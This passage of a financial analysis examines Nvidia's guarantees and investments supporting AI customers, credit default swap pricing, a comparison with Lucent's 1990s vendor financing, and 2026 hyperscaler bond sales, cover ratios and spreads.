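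Whether the arrangement is harmful depends on who rents the chips from Aspen in step five. If the renters are hospitals and banks that pay from their ordinary income, Nvidia has brought forward a purchase that somebody was going to pay for. If the renter is an AI developer that depends on Nvidia's investment, the demand may disappear when Nvidia stops investing.

According to its accounts, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July, when its revenue was $177.8 billion. If those companies had spent all of that money on Nvidia's chips, it would have made up about 24% of revenue. The true share must be lower, because the companies also pay for staff, buildings and electricity. The effect of guarantees on revenue is harder to estimate this way, because Nvidia pays no cash when it signs one and $1 of guarantee can support several dollars of borrowing.

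Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expected the leading AI developers to account for about 15% of the company's data centre revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reported. In August she had forecast that they would make up about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, according to Fortune (2026). Most of Nvidia's sales therefore go to customers with other sources of income, but a growing share goes to customers that depend on outside funding.

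### Critics and supporters

Critics ask why a company with such a popular product has to find money for its buyers. Fierce Network's *Nvidia's $500B private equity AI funding deal isn't a good sign* argued that customers outside the hyperscalers did not have enough demand, or at least enough ability to pay, to sustain Nvidia's growth. The analyst Scott Raynovich told the site he was nervous because Nvidia's news had shifted from technology to finance. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities said the optimistic case assumed infinite demand for AI. UBS's analysts raised the circularity concern more mildly.

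Their fears resemble ZeroHedge's warning in June that one customer's trouble could spread. ZeroHedge was thinking mainly of the hyperscalers, but Nvidia's $105 billion of support for OpenAI means that trouble could now spread through Nvidia too.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the charge of circularity "ridiculous", Stan reported. Kress gave a fuller defence in August, saying that the investments would earn excellent returns, that "our risk is limited", and that if one customer changed its plans, others could use Nvidia's platform. The last claim is mostly right for a single customer while chips are scarce. It is less convincing for the Ohio guarantee, which covers buildings and electricity that have to stay there.

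The supporters' best argument is that the guarantees help smaller cloud companies borrow more cheaply. On its own name, such a company cannot borrow as cheaply as Amazon or Alphabet, even if its customers are equally good. About half of Nvidia's data centre business already comes from customers beyond the hyperscalers, according to Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business* (2026), so cheaper finance for them could matter a good deal. The plan also protects Nvidia, since several hyperscalers design chips that compete with its own. CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald called it "another competitive moat".

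That explanation accounts for Nvidia's behaviour better than the claim that demand has dried up. In August CoreWeave said that several buyers were competing for each chip it installed. Nebius, another neocloud, said it could sell all the capacity it planned for 2027, and its customers were paying in advance for 50% to 60% of the spending on four large contracts.

But some of those customers are AI developers whose ability to pay depends on investors. Fierce Network pointed out that Microsoft's order backlog had grown by 84% in a year, but by only 25% without OpenAI. As SiliconANGLE put it, "Independent capital does not create independent demand." Its analysts guessed that if the $500 billion plan went ahead, the chance of a broad break beginning in 2027 would fall from 10% to 5%, while the chance of one beginning in 2030 would rise from 20% to 30%. The exact percentages deserve little trust,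 but the direction is plausible. Easier financing helps sound projects survive a year when bond investors are reluctant to lend, but it also lets the industry build more capacity before anyone knows whether there is too much.

The analyst Roy Chua, who described himself as both bullish and bearish, told Fierce Network that the plan would let more people share in AI's gains but could also bring in pension funds and widen the "blast radius" of a failure. The investors who gain access to the profits would also bear the losses above Nvidia's share.

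### The price of insuring Nvidia's debt

Traders in insurance against an Nvidia default reacted before the company signed anything in Ohio. On Monday 27 July, the price of a five-year credit default swap on Nvidia rose by about 14 basis points to a record of roughly 82, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%.

| Date in 2026 | Price (basis points) | Yearly cost of insuring $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July jump | About 68 | $68,000 |
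| 27 July | 82 | $82,000 |
| 20 November | 145.45 | $145,450 |
| 24 November | 142.66 | $142,660 |
| 25 November | New record, above 145.45 | More than $145,450 |

With the formula used for Oracle and the same assumed 40% recovery for lenders, the July price of insuring Nvidia's debt implies a 1.4% chance of default a year. The November price implies 2.4% a year, or about 11% over five years. These are almost certainly overestimates for a company with Nvidia's cash flow. Still, investors who bought Nvidia's five-year bonds in June accepted an extra yield of 35 basis points, and by late November insuring those bonds cost more than four times that, about as much as insuring Oracle's debt had cost in December 2025.

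The July record was less significant than it sounds, because these swaps had been trading actively only since November 2025. 财联社 also reported that swaps on Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom had all reached records in the days around the Nvidia jump. Much of the concern was therefore about the sector. Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies complained of debt markets flooded with supply and of "financial alchemy" between companies. By October demand for swaps had risen even for Apple and Microsoft, and Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) noted that none of the companies involved had defaulted or suggested that it might.

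Changes in Nvidia's leadership also contributed to the November rise. Huang left his job as chief executive that month and Kress stepped in, until the board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia's shares jumped by more than 30% that day, but the cost of the swaps barely fell. Two days later S&P warned that it might lower Nvidia's AA rating by one step within 90 days, 财联社 reported. S&P cited weak board oversight and succession planning, not the guarantees. The increase since July therefore doesn't reflect only the market's view of Nvidia's support for OpenAI.

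### Lucent, Nortel and the telecom customers

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent and Nortel, the two largest North American equipment makers that lent money to telecom carriers in the late 1990s. Lucent promised customers $8.1 billion in loans. Nortel promised $3.1 billion, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding.

Lucent had committed $2 billion to one of its borrowers, the carrier WinStar. When WinStar ran into difficulty, Lucent refused it a final $90 million. WinStar went bankrupt, and Lucent wrote off $700 million. Across all its customers, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad loans in 2001 and 2002, or 43% of what it had promised.

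Tunguz calculated in 2025 that Nvidia's exposure was far larger than Lucent's relative to revenue, at 67% against 24%. But $100 billion of his $110 billion was the planned investment in OpenAI, and Nvidia's revenue has since more than doubled. The guarantees now make a better comparison. Nvidia's revenue for the current financial year should be about $424 billion, if its forecast of $130 billion for the last quarter is right:

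| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to customers | $8.1bn of loans | $118bn of guarantees |
| Share of a year's revenue | 24% | 28% |
| Time needed to cover it from cash flow | More than 25 years | About nine months |

Nvidia's guarantees and Lucent's loan promises look similar as shares of revenue, and adding Nvidia's rental agreements and leases would raise its share to 41%. But the two companies' cash flows are hardly comparable. If Nvidia lost 43% of the amount it has guaranteed, as Lucent did on its loan promises, it would owe about $51 billion, less than four months of free cash flow at the spring rate.

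Lucent also paid out cash up front when it made a loan, whereas Nvidia pays only after a default. Regulators found that Lucent had misreported $1.1 billion of revenue, which hid how weak its business had become, but Tunguz found no sign of anything similar at Nvidia. In 2000, customers were using only a tiny fraction of the fibre networks' potential capacity, while AI companies are still short of chips.

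Nvidia's guarantees are riskier than Lucent's lending in two ways. Lucent could refuse to lend WinStar more money, but Nvidia cannot withdraw a guarantee when its customer gets into trouble, which is why lenders value it. Nvidia's guarantees are also much more concentrated, with 89% of the guaranteed amount depending on OpenAI. The telecom lenders did not depend on a single company, although spreading the risk did not save them, since 47 of the young carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

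Falling revenue hurt Lucent more than bad loans did. Its yearly revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, partly because it spun off divisions. The drop was more than seven times the $3.5 billion it set aside for customers' debts. Nvidia would probably also suffer more from lost sales than from its guarantees. If OpenAI and the neoclouds could no longer pay, Nvidia could afford to honour its guarantees for some time, but it would already have lost their orders.

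## Amazon's July bond sale and the bond market's later response

Orders for Nvidia's chips depend partly on how willingly investors lend to its customers, and three weeks after Nvidia's own bond sale, investors were less eager to lend. On Tuesday 7 July 2026, Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds, the same amount as Nvidia. Investors' orders peaked at $62 billion, or 2.5 times the bonds on offer, compared with peaks of 3.4 times for Nvidia's sale and 3.2 times for Amazon's $37 billion sale in March.

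Amazon also had to offer a new-issue concession, which is extra yield compared with a borrower's bonds that are already trading. Gerut (2026) reported in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* that the concession was 18 to 21 basis points on the longest bonds. Bank of America's analysts wrote that investors were "pushing back", though not yet seriously. They judged it the weakest new issue by a hyperscaler since Meta's in October 2025. They can't have based that on orders alone, because Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported about $125 billion of orders for Meta's $30 billion of bonds, which works out to a cover ratio of 4.2.

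Amazon's order book looked even weaker after the banks cut the spread. They cut it by 20 basis points on the 40-year bonds, to about 125, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). Total orders then fell to about $41 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. Amazon lost a third of its orders, whereas the average sale in the Hotchkiss study lost less than a fifth. Many investors evidently wanted the bonds only at the opening price.

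Amazon had collected $148.5 billion of operating cash over the previous year, but capital expenditure had used up almost all of it, and free cash flow had fallen from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Including this sale, Amazon had issued $92 billion of debt in 2026. It told the banks that it had now met its dollar funding needs for the year, but spreads on hyperscalers' bonds still widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day, so investors who already held such bonds lost money too.

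### What 20 basis points costs

On $1 billion of bonds, an extra 20 basis points comes to:

$1 billion × 0.20% = $2 million a year

That is unlikely to stop anyone from building a data centre. On the assumptions used earlier for Duprey's $750 billion (a five-year life, a 60% margin and a 10% return), $1 billion of equipment has to bring in about $440 million of revenue a year. Raising the required return to 10.2% adds about $2 million, or 0.5%, and forecasts of AI revenue are far too imprecise for that difference to matter. An extra 90 basis points, roughly what Meta faced by November, would add about $10 million, which probably wouldn't change the decision either.

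Higher spreads start to limit construction when they reach several percentage points, as they have for Oracle, or when lenders refuse to lend at all. Amazon's concession matters mainly because it suggests how close the market was to its limit. If investors wanted an extra 20 basis points to buy this $25 billion of bonds, they might want much more to buy the next $25 billion.

### Slok's cover ratio and Amazon's

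Eight days after the sale, Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, showed in *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026) that the hyperscalers' cover ratio had fallen from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. Ma reported that the ratio for all investment-grade bonds had fallen by only about half a point over the same period, so investors had not simply run out of money for bonds.

Amazon's peak ratio of 2.5 does not contradict this, because the answer depends on when one counts the orders:

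62 ÷ 25 = 2.5 at the peak

41 ÷ 25 = 1.6 after the banks cut the spread

The second figure is below 2. Slok also defines the ratio for each tranche, and the average across tranches can differ from the ratio for the whole sale. Suppose a company sells $5 billion of five-year bonds and receives $15 billion of orders, and sells $1 billion of 40-year bonds and receives $1 billion of orders. The ratio for the whole sale is 2.7, but the simple average of the two tranches is 2.

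Slok's figures may exaggerate the decline if they use peak orders for February and final orders for July. Measured by peak orders both times, Amazon's ratio fell from 3.2 to 2.5, a much smaller drop. Few hyperscalers sell bonds in any one month, so the figures also partly compare different companies, and February's included Oracle's record order book.

Apollo describes itself as "a key financing partner" for innovative industries, and it later arranged SpaceX's chip lease. It lends in this market, so it benefits if companies conclude that public bond investors can't provide all the money they need, or if everyone comes to expect wider spreads. However, Slok's data come from Bloomberg, and Bank of America saw the same change in direction, so there is more reason to doubt the size of the fall than the fall itself.

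### Reconciling the 2026 totals

Much of the concern in July was about the volume of borrowing, for which sources gave three different totals. Yahoo Finance's *AI’s $182 Billion Borrowing Spree Could Become Its Biggest Risk Yet* (2026) took its figure from a Bloomberg count. Ma cited S&P's figure of $225 billion, and Axios cited a figure of nearly $302 billion from S&P Global Market Intelligence.

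| Total | Companies | Counted up to | Type of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $182bn | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX | About 10 July | Investment-grade bonds |
| $225bn | Hyperscalers and "related entities" such as Nvidia | Midyear | Bonds |
| $302bn | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 22 July | Bonds and new shares |

The smallest total seems to cover only bonds sold in US dollars. Amazon had sold $62 billion of those in two sales. Alphabet had sold $20 billion in February, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion* (2026), and the other four companies had sold $25 billion each:

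62 + 20 + (4 × 25) = $182 billion

The companies had also borrowed in euros, pounds, Swiss francs, yen and Canadian dollars. Bank of America's total for the hyperscalers alone, $194 billion, must include these bonds, and it can be used to rebuild the other two totals. Taking out Amazon's July sale and adding Nvidia and SpaceX gives a figure close to S&P's:

194 − 25 + 50 = $219 billion

For the largest total, Nvidia and SpaceX drop out again and share sales come in. Alphabet had raised nearly $85 billion from shares and Oracle $5 billion from preferred stock:

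194 + 85 + 5 = $284 billion

Oracle was also selling $20 billion of ordinary shares between June and August, which could account for most of the remaining $18 billion. The three totals therefore cover largely the same bonds. About a third of the $302 billion came from selling shares, so the figure should not appear in headlines about debt.

Broader counts were higher. Bloomberg put AI-linked debt sales worldwide at about $335 billion after Amazon's sale, and Goldman Sachs put AI-related bonds and loans at $489 billion later in July. By the end of October, hyperscalers and data centre developers had borrowed more than $313 billion in 2026, almost three times as much as in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). This figure is lower than Bloomberg's July total, so it must cover fewer companies or fewer kinds of debt.

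### Sales from August to November

Amazon's July sale turned out to be the low point for order books, but the recovery came at a price. These are the main dollar sales, with Meta's in April for comparison:

| Date in 2026 | Borrower and amount | Peak orders | Cover ratio | Spread on the longest bond quoted (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Meta, $25bn | $96bn | 3.8 | About 130 |
| 15 June | Nvidia, $25bn | $85bn | 3.4 | 65 (30 years) |
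| 7 July | Amazon, $25bn | $62bn | 2.5 | 125 (40 years) |
| August | Alphabet, $25bn | $115bn | 4.6 | 130 (40 years) |
| 29 October | Microsoft, about $25bn | Over $100bn | Over 4 | 135 at the start (40 years) |
| 3 November | Meta, $15bn | $58bn | 3.9 | 220 (30 years) |

Tech bonds sold off later in July, partly because Alphabet raised its spending plan and reported its first negative free cash flow since its 2004 listing. In August Alphabet attracted almost twice as many orders as Amazon had, but it opened with concessions of up to 40 basis points, about double what Amazon paid in July, Outlook Business reported. The banks then cut the 40-year spread from 155 to 130 basis points, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). Alphabet also said it planned to sell bonds in the United States twice a year, which makes it easier for investors to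 set money aside.

In September, Amazon sold its first bonds in pounds, raising £4.25 billion. Final orders were 2.5 times that amount, half the ratio for Alphabet's sale in pounds in February. Bahceli quoted the fund manager Gordon Shannon in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale* as saying that demand was "not unlimited". The European Central Bank had warned that month that hyperscalers might crowd other borrowers out of the euro market.

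Microsoft's bond sale on 29 October was its first in the US investment-grade market in more than nine years, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reported that investors ordered more than four times as many bonds as Microsoft offered.

Between April and November, the ratio of orders to bonds offered hardly changed for Meta's dollar debt, but the spread on its long-term bonds rose by almost 90 basis points, to 220, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). The banks had first proposed a spread of 250 basis points. Meta had to offer investors a much higher spread to attract similar demand relative to the size of the sale.

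The next day Meta sold €9 billion of bonds and drew €53 billion of orders, a European record for a company. Orders were 5.9 times the amount sold, compared with about 2.8 times for Alphabet's €6 billion sale two days earlier. *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that, despite the stronger demand, Meta paid spreads about 1.4 times as wide as Alphabet's. On bonds due in the mid-2040s, Meta paid 263 basis points over the euro benchmark rate and Alphabet paid 185.

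No large hyperscaler bond sale is known to have failed or been withdrawn between July and early December. The closest case was a Meta data centre deal in the summer, which The Next Web reported had met a "lukewarm response". But the lack of failures is only limited evidence of strong demand, because companies tend not to sell bonds when they expect bad terms. Oracle had said it did not plan to borrow more in 2026, so it did not try to sell new bonds at the yields its existing ones reached in December. Others turned to new currencies or to shareholders. Alphabet's first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars drew about $5 billion of early orders on 12 November, some of them from the banks arranging the sales, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Meta was expanding plans for a share sale that could reach $97.5 billion, according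 to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026).

News reports seldom quote prices for Nvidia's June bonds, but the price of the five-year tranche can be roughly estimated. Five-year government yields had risen by about 0.6 percentage points by November. If Nvidia's spread had stayed at 35 basis points, the rise in yields alone would have cut the bond's price to about 97.5 cents on the dollar. If the spread had also risen by as much as Nvidia's default swaps did between July and late November, the price would have been about 95 cents. Buyers would have had a modest loss, much of it due to higher government yields rather than to Nvidia.

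### Too many bonds or greater fear of default

A spread can widen because investors think a borrower is more likely to default, or because they already own as much of its debt as they can hold, however safe they think it is.

Funds and insurers usually limit how much they will hold of one company or sector. For example, a hypothetical $100 billion bond fund might hold $8 billion of AI companies' bonds and have a 10% limit on them. It then receives $10 billion of new money. If 49% of the new bonds on offer are linked to AI and the fund buys in proportion, it will buy $4.9 billion and end up at 11.7%. To stay within its limit, it can buy only $3 billion. It has to turn down almost 40% of its share even if it is certain that every borrower will repay. The banks must then offer a wider spread to attract other buyers.

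The 49% figure has a published source but is doubtful. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026) attributes it to the *Wall Street Journal* and describes it as the AI-linked share of new investment-grade bonds in 2026. Slok had also said "nearly half" in May, according to crypto.news' *AI is no longer just an equity story*. But hyperscalers accounted for only 9% of investment-grade supply up to 9 July, according to a Goldman Sachs chart in Montgomery Investment Management's *Watching hyperscaler debt* (2026). If both figures were shares of the same total, AI borrowing would be more than five times the hyperscalers' own. In Bank of America's count, it was only 1.4 times as large, with $270 billion of AI borrowing in total and $194 billion by hyperscalers.

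The 49% must therefore either cover a much wider group, perhaps including electricity companies and other suppliers, or be a share of net issuance, meaning new bonds minus those that companies repaid. The second explanation is plausible because crypto.news describes Slok's 38% figure for junk bonds as a share of net issuance. Net issuance would also be the better measure here, because investors whose old bonds have just been repaid can put that money into new ones.

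A fund can reach its limit on exposure to one company sooner than its list of bonds would suggest. If it has lent to a data centre leased to Meta, for example, it may have little room left for Meta's own bonds. The investment firm Ares, quoted by IEEE ComSoc, looked at more than 100 financings of data centres and similar projects and found that the risk in all of them depended on eight companies.

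Several kinds of evidence can help separate the two causes:

- **The safest borrowers.** Pressure from supply should raise spreads even for companies that almost nobody expects to default.
- **Gaps between borrowers.** Fear of default should hurt weak companies much more than strong ones, whichever of them has sold more bonds.
- **Default swaps.** Selling this insurance takes up less of an investor's cash than buying a bond, so a glut of bonds should move bond spreads more than swap prices.
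- **Government bonds.** If new corporate bonds push up government yields too, investors are making room for supply.

Most of the evidence from the summer pointed to the supply of bonds. JPMorgan's strategists said spreads had widened because the market was trying to price in "an accelerating pace of issuance", Ma reported. MUFG (2026), the Japanese bank, noted that the gap between short-term and long-term tech spreads had grown because companies were selling so many bonds maturing in 10 to 40 years. Economists at AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, found that hyperscalers' bond announcements raised ten-year US government yields by nearly 4 basis points, partly through the extra supply, Newsroom America (2026) reported. Amazon's credit quality can't explain that rise in government yields.

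Microsoft is the clearest case, because its top AAA rating gave it little advantage at the start of its bond sale. Only one other listed US company has that rating, but InternetUA reported that Microsoft's 40-year bonds opened at a spread of 135 basis points, the same as similar bonds from lower-rated Alphabet and Amazon. The banks very likely cut the spread afterwards, so Microsoft may have ended up paying somewhat less than the other two.

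Swap prices are harder to interpret. Swap prices for AI companies rose in July, and in Apollo's *The market is asking questions* (2026), Slok connected the rise with doubts about whether the spending would pay off. But banks that hold too much AI debt buy swaps to reduce their exposure, as they did with Oracle, so a glut of bonds can also raise swap prices.

By November, the supply of bonds was no longer enough to explain spreads. Alphabet had sold more than $114 billion of debt since the start of 2025, more than any other AI borrower and far more than Meta. If the main cause had been limits on how much of each company's debt investors could hold, Alphabet, not Meta, should have paid the wider spread in euros. Part of Meta's premium may reflect its being new to that market, but it had also just reported a free cash flow deficit of $2.12 billion, and S&P had changed its outlook to negative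 on 30 October. In dollars, long-term spreads for Amazon and Alphabet were only about 10 basis points wider in October than Amazon's had been in July. Unless most of Meta's 90-basis-point increase came before July, it was therefore specific to Meta.

Investors probably feared a downgrade more than a default. Moody's still rated Meta Aa3 and expected it to keep more cash than debt. In January the credit manager John Lloyd had said that if AI "blows up", the tech giants' shares would suffer but their credit would probably stay "very solid", according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*. That is more reassuring for a pension fund that can hold Meta's bonds for 30 years than for an investor who has to sell early, because a 90-basis-point rise in the spread cuts the price of a 30-year bond by about 11%, even if Meta never misses a payment.
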